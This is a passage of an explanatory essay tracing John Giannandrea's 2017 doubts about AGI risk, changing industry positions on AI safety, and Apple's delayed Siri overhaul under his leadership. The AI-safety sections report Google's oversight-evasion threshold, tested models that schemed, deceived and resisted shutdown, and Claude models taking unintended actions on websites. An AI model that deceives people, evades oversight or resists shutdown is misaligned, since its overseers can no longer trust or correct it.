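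This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed supply of worry and that fear of extinction uses it up. But reading five headlines is very different from hearing the same warning for years. Hoes and Gilardi also measured only what people said in a survey, while much of the complaint about distraction is that money, research and lawmakers' time spent on superintelligence can't go to problems such as parole software. Those resources are limited in a way that concern may not be.

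The warnings may also affect the public less than Giannandrea feared or Musk hoped. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) conclude that campaigns built on existential risk haven't produced lasting public engagement, and that concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health.

Giannandrea said the people who got "very concerned" were those who don't understand the technology. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* gives this some support. It describes a University College London survey that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI, and existential threats were not the main answer. However, a person can worry most about misinformation and still think there is a one-in-twenty chance of disaster. Russell was also among those concerned, and he understood the technology as well as anyone.

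### Google's position since 2017

Google now plans for several of the dangers that Giannandrea thought had received too much attention. In April 2025 its AI lab, Google DeepMind, published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which concentrates on misuse by people and on misalignment, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions. Allan Dafoe, who had argued against Etzioni nine years earlier and now works at the lab, co-wrote the paper.

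Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), first published in 2024 and last revised in April 2026, sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack. Google tests each new frontier model against these thresholds before its first general release. If a model crosses one of the more serious thresholds, Google's reviewers must accept a written safety case before the company releases the model widely.

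A model reaches the threshold for stealth when it understands its situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out the model "significantly undermining human control". From then on Google must periodically assess the risk, including the risk from using the model inside the company. Another threshold covers a model that can do the work of any Google team that improves AI. Google warns that such a model could be catastrophic in the wrong hands if there were no defence against "potentially superhuman AI systems".

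These rules give Google a lot of discretion. It judges its own models and admits that the judgement is partly subjective. The rules also let it consider, when weighing the risk of misuse, that a rival's model is already just as dangerous. In September 2026 Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Withholding a model costs money, so it is better evidence of concern than a document. But that year Google also moved its 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into its global affairs department, and Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reported fears that the team would lose independence and access.

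The change in tone is clearest in an August 2026 interview with Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer. She told Royle (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*, that the odds of AI causing human extinction were "not zero" and that any more exact figure would be a guess. She added that it would "be irresponsible of us not to talk about existential risk", whereas Giannandrea had used almost the same word to express the opposite view.

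"Not zero" is a very weak claim. Google changed its mind in response to systems that didn't exist in 2017, so the change doesn't prove that Giannandrea was wrong then. But it does count against the idea that precautions can wait. Almost ten years after *Concrete Problems*, Google still described its framework as based on "early and evolving research". Dario Amodei, one of that paper's lead authors, now runs Anthropic and has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%.

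### Misbehaving models and the sceptics' reply

Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) noted that some models had schemed and deceived people in test scenarios to achieve their goals. Researchers design such scenarios to bring out bad behaviour, so they show what a model can do more than what it usually does. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, and described the impact as minimal.

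Giannandrea had expected the ethical problems to come after superhuman intelligence, if at all. These models aren't superhuman at every task, but their developers already have to deal with them doing things nobody asked for. That is evidence that work on controlling AI was worth starting early. It is much weaker evidence for an apocalypse, because a model that misuses a website is still very far from being able to overpower humanity.

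The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best current case for Giannandrea's side in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world. An invention has to become a useful product, and then people and organizations have to change how they work before it has large effects. This process is especially slow where mistakes are dangerous, as in hospitals. They therefore expect that people will have time to notice problems and fix them with familiar tools such as audits, monitoring and fail-safes. They regard catastrophic misalignment as the most speculative of the risks they discuss, and warn that drastic measures against it, such as restricting powerful AI to a few companies, could do harm by concentrating power.

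Narayanan and Kapoor give a reason to think there will be enough time, which Giannandrea did not. Their argument is convincing for hospitals and courts, but less so for AI that companies use internally to build better AI, because a lab can adopt its own model as soon as it works. This is partly why Google's framework covers internal use.

Later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a statement of common ground with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. Both sides agreed that nobody has solved alignment, the problem of making AI do what its developers intend, and that governments need to be able to track what AI companies are doing. The second point is close to the "insight" Musk asked for in 2017. Other sceptics have conceded less. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, disputes each step of the argument from an explosion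 in machine intelligence to human extinction.

### Musk as an AI developer

Musk now builds the technology he warned about. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and a few months later he announced his own AI company, xAI. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists xAI's risk management framework as one of twelve such policies.

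He hasn't renounced his fears, and in early 2025 he still put the chance of "annihilation" at about 20%. But his most prominent forecasts in 2026 have been cheerful. He told The Economist that "money won't matter in 2036" because AI and robots will make goods cheap. Royle contrasted his utopian picture with the alarm of other technology leaders. Ibrahim, who thinks it irresponsible not to discuss extinction, doesn't believe anyone can predict the future that precisely.

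Musk's critics can fairly ask why someone who called AI "the scariest problem" would build more of it. One possible answer is that others will build it anyway, so a worried person should want a say in how it is built. But every rival can reason the same way, which leads to the race Musk warned about in September 2017.

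## Giannandrea at Apple and the arrival of large language models

In April 2018, seven months after the interview, Apple hired Giannandrea from Google. That December it promoted him to its executive team, in charge of machine learning and AI. He also took over Siri, the voice assistant Apple had launched in 2011, which Google's and Amazon's assistants had since overtaken.

*Why Apple Still Hasn't Cracked AI* (Gurman and Bennett, 2025), a Bloomberg Businessweek investigation published that May, gives the most detailed account of what followed. According to extracts in MacDailyNews, Craig Federighi, Apple's software chief, was delighted to be rid of Siri, which had already changed hands several times. He told his staff that Giannandrea was "exactly the kind of person we needed for AI."

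Gurman and Bennett relied mostly on unnamed Apple executives and employees, as did the other newspapers that investigated Apple's AI troubles that spring. Apple was reassigning jobs by then, and many of these sources had an interest in who got the blame.

Ma (2025) reported in *How Apple Fumbled Siri's AI Makeover*, for the technology news site The Information, that Giannandrea seemed sure Siri would improve once Apple trained it on more suitable data and got better at gathering facts from the web. This was a sensible plan for the kind of assistant Siri was in 2018, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

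### What he reportedly thought of chatbots

ChatGPT took Apple by surprise. One senior executive told Gurman and Bennett that Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features the company later built, "wasn't even an idea" before then. Another pointed out that OpenAI's work was no secret and that anyone watching the market should have seen it coming.

According to Ma, Giannandrea told his staff that he saw little benefit to users in products such as ChatGPT. Gurman and Bennett reported a somewhat different objection. As iClarified's *Why Apple Still Can't Catch Up in AI* (2025) summarized it, he argued inside Apple that consumers generally distrusted generative AI and often asked to switch it off.

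He may well have been right about the distrust, but people can distrust a product and still use it every day. Requests to turn a feature off come from people who dislike it, so they are a poor guide to how many others want it.

Colleagues said Giannandrea thought people wanted an assistant to be "an interface for controlling devices", and that he still thought so in 2025. The blog post *Giannandrea Downplays The Significance Of AI Chatbots*, which quotes this part of Bloomberg's reporting, partly agrees with him. On a phone or computer, buttons and sliders guide the user, while a chatbot offers only an empty box. But a large language model is also a very good way to control a device if engineers connect it to enough of the device's functions. It may be the best way on a watch or speaker, where people mostly talk. If so, Giannandrea needed the technology behind chatbots for his own plan, even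 though he was sceptical of chatbots themselves.

In early 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release, Giannandrea asked Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, for more of the processors used to train AI models. Apple's data centres had about 50,000 of them, all more than five years old, while Microsoft, Google and Meta were buying hundreds of thousands. Cook approved doubling the chip budget, but the finance chief, Luca Maestri, cut the increase to less than half of that and encouraged the team to use its existing chips more efficiently. This account comes from the New York Times, as summarized in MacRumors' *NYT* (2025). heise online's *Apple's CFO allegedly blocked the procurement of GPUs* attributes it to five people familiar with the process. Apple said it had met the request over time, according to Laptop Mag's *Inside Apple’s AI struggles*.

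When Apple was choosing a chatbot to connect to Siri in 2024, Giannandrea argued for Google's Gemini over ChatGPT because he was worried about OpenAI's handling of personal data, but Apple's corporate development team overruled him. Mehta (2025), in *Ex-Siri head reportedly wanted Apple to choose Google’s Gemini over ChatGPT*, adds that Giannandrea doubted ChatGPT would last.

### Apple Intelligence and the delayed Siri

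Apple announced Apple Intelligence on 10 June 2024, at its annual developer conference. It included help with writing, custom emoji and a link to ChatGPT. Fortune (2024) praised Apple for building the features carefully into its operating system, while Google and Meta seemed to be trying everything at once.

Apple's boldest promise was that Siri would be able to use the information on a person's phone. In the demonstration, a woman asked about her mother's flight and their lunch plans. Siri found the flight details in her email and the lunch plans in her messages, and plotted a route.

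Members of the Siri team were surprised because they had never seen a working version. The only new feature running on their test devices was a coloured ribbon that pulsed around the edge of the screen, a former employee told Ma, as quoted in 9to5Mac's *This is how Apple’s big Siri shake-up happened, per report*. Gurman and Bennett's sources said Apple had shown videos of an early prototype. Either way, Apple had broken its habit of announcing only what already worked on test devices.

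That September, Apple advertised the iPhone 16 as "built from the ground up" for Apple Intelligence, but the phone went on sale without it. The first features arrived later in the autumn. On 7 March 2025, Apple postponed the new Siri (TidBITS, 2025).

Robby Walker, who ran Siri under Giannandrea, told staff that the new features worked only two-thirds to 80% of the time, according to a report quoted by Willison (2025) in *Apple's Siri Chief Calls AI Delays Ugly and Embarrassing, Promises Fixes*. Mistakes can do more harm in an assistant that acts on them, which could send its owner to the wrong airport, than in a chatbot, where the user can spot a bad answer and ask again.

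Apple had made the problem harder by splitting Siri in two to save time. Old code handled jobs such as setting alarms, and new code handled requests that drew on personal data. Employees told Gurman and Bennett that features that looked good separately failed when engineers put the halves together.

On 20 March Apple told its staff that Mike Rockwell, who had led development of its Vision Pro headset, would take over Siri and report to Federighi. Bloomberg reported that Cook had lost confidence in Giannandrea's ability "to execute on product development" (cited in Nusca, 2025, *Why Apple made changes to Siri leadership*). On 24 April *Apple to strip secret robotics unit from AI chief* (Gurman, 2025) reported that Giannandrea would lose robotics too.

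This left him with AI research and the development of Apple's own large language models, but no products. He told colleagues he was relieved that Siri was someone else's problem, and that he didn't want to leave before the company's AI work was in proper shape.

### His retirement and the rebuilt Siri

Apple announced Giannandrea's retirement on 1 December 2025. It said he had "played a key role" in its AI strategy, built "a world-class team" and led it in developing critical technologies. Cook thanked him for helping Apple "continue to innovate". Apple did not mention the delay, though it credited Federighi with overseeing the more personal Siri due the next year. Bloomberg's *Apple AI Head John Giannandrea to Leave After Chaotic Stint* (2025) was much more critical, describing "a tumultuous tenure that included a fumbled entry into generative AI".

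His successor, Amar Subramanya, came from Microsoft but had spent 16 years at Google, where he was head of engineering for the Gemini assistant. He took over Apple's foundation models (its own large language models), machine learning research and AI safety, and reported to Federighi instead of Cook. Giannandrea stayed on as an adviser until mid-April 2026, when his last stock grant was due. Gurman expected him to join company boards and advise start-ups, according to MacRumors' *Apple's AI Chief John Giannandrea Departs This Week* (2026).

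Apple presented the new Siri in June 2026, two years after first promising it. Rockwell said his team had torn down the old version and rebuilt it "from the ground up" (Christoffel, 2026, *Apple explains why Siri’s major iOS 27 overhaul took so long*). The new Siri runs on Gemini models, but it isn't Google's Gemini assistant. "The amount of Google Assistant we use is none," Federighi said, adding that Apple used none of the Gemini models that Google deploys (MacDailyNews, 2026, *New Apple Foundation Models contain 'none' of Google's Gemini Assistant*). Both claims can be true if Apple's models are based on Gemini but differ from the versions in Google's products.

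In 2024, Giannandrea wanted Gemini only as a chatbot that Siri could call on, but Apple ended up relying on Google for much more.

### Why Apple fell behind

Some of the reporting puts much of the blame on Giannandrea's management. More than half a dozen former members of his group told Ma that poor leadership was the cause, and singled out Walker for lacking ambition. Other engineers at Apple called the group, known as AI/ML, "AIMLess". The group first planned to build a small language model for the phone and a large one for the cloud, nicknamed Mini Mouse and Mighty Mouse, then switched to a single large cloud model, and then changed course several more times. AppleInsider's *Behind the scenes, Siri's failed iOS 18 upgrade* reports that in 2023 Walker turned down a proposal to use large language models to help Siri notice when a user was in distress, because he wanted to concentrate on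 the next release.

A manager could fail in these ways whatever he thought about the future of AI. Several other explanations have little to do with Giannandrea.

Several colleagues told Gurman and Bennett that Federighi didn't see AI as a core capability for phones and computers, and didn't want it to take resources from the yearly software updates. He had resisted arguments for AI as early as 2014, four years before Giannandrea arrived. But Federighi gained power from the reorganization, so people who lost by it had a motive to criticize him. In one story that seems to favour him, he was "shocked" to find, weeks before the planned release, that the new Siri features didn't work on his own phone. The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *The Unsolved Puzzle of Apple Computer's "AI" Misadventures Over the Past Year*, couldn't tell whether the source was trying to help Federighi or hurt him.

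Training a competitive large language model takes a great many modern chips, and Apple had too few, so it had to negotiate with Google and Amazon for computing power. The shortage helps explain why Apple was slow to catch up after 2022, but not why it had nothing to match ChatGPT when it came out, since Giannandrea made his request only afterward.

Apple had 2.35 billion active devices but was far stricter than its rivals about letting researchers use customers' data. "There are a thousand noes for everything in this area," one person told Gurman and Bennett. Apple also let websites opt out of having their text used for training, and many did. To compensate, it generated artificial text and compared it with real emails on customers' phones, without the emails leaving the phones. These privacy rules probably slowed the work on a personal Siri, but they don't explain the lack of a chatbot as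 well, because OpenAI built ChatGPT without access to anyone's phone.

Apple releases its main software once a year and prides itself on products that simply work. The commentator John Voorhees, responding to the investigation by Gurman and Bennett, called the rapid updating of AI models "the antithesis" of that yearly cycle. DeLong thought reliability might be the key problem, since generative AI makes things up and fails in unusual cases. Steve Jobs, Apple's co-founder, had believed the company should show customers what they ought to want, which is nearly the opposite of giving them an empty text box. For years, Apple's engineers could build features only with the company's own models. Federighi's side lifted that rule for Siri in 2025, allowing outside open-source models.

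Apple's decisions without Giannandrea are some evidence that its caution was not mainly his. Oreskovic (2025) reported that in September 2025, six months after he lost control of Siri, the company had a capable chatbot called Veritas that employees used for testing, but had no plans to release it to the public. John Ternus replaced Cook as chief executive on 1 September 2026. That November, Levytam (2026), in *Ternus Reportedly Urges Federighi to Accelerate Apple's AI Plans*, reported that Ternus had pressed Federighi in a private meeting for a more ambitious plan. AppleInsider's *Apple leadership may have differing views on AI strategy* (2026) judged that Apple had seemingly kept to the strategy Giannandrea set. That could mean that his influence continued without him, or that his views had suited Apple all along.

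Gurman blamed Apple's structure. He wrote that the top of the company "is run like a small family business" and that outsiders don't have enough power to change it. What happened to the chip budget fits this explanation, since Giannandrea persuaded the chief executive and still didn't get what he asked for.

### Whether one doubt led to the other

Giannandrea's doubts about general AI in 2017 don't by themselves explain why he would miss ChatGPT, though critics could easily link the two. Whether AGI is near is a separate question from whether people want chatbots, because the first depends on technology and the second on customers. Someone could expect AGI to take a century and still bet that millions of people would like a program that drafts their letters, or expect it within five years and think that typing into a box is a clumsy way to use it.

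Bloomberg describes Giannandrea as "conservative about the pace of AI development and skeptical about the value of chatbots", and says that he saw little urgent threat from OpenAI, Meta or Google. It tentatively suggests that, given these views, his "purported lack of urgency" might be philosophical as well as a matter of temperament.

The first doubt could plausibly have contributed to the second. The ChatGPT of 2022 made a lot of mistakes. Someone who expected slow progress would assume that it would keep making them for years, and so would worry less about the next version and think Apple could safely wait. Still, the reasons that colleagues attribute to Giannandrea are about trust, privacy and the control of devices, and none of these depends on how far away AGI is.

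Both doubts may instead have come from his old belief, taken from Engelbart, that computers should augment people. Someone who thinks of a computer as a tool will naturally want an assistant that operates the phone, and may see less point in one that chats. His request for chips also counts against the neat explanation, because he wanted to spend heavily on this technology within months of seeing what it could do.

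A brief search found no public statement by Giannandrea about AGI or AI risk since he joined Apple. The closest evidence is Bloomberg's second-hand description of him as conservative about the pace of AI, which suggests that he hadn't changed his mind much by 2025.
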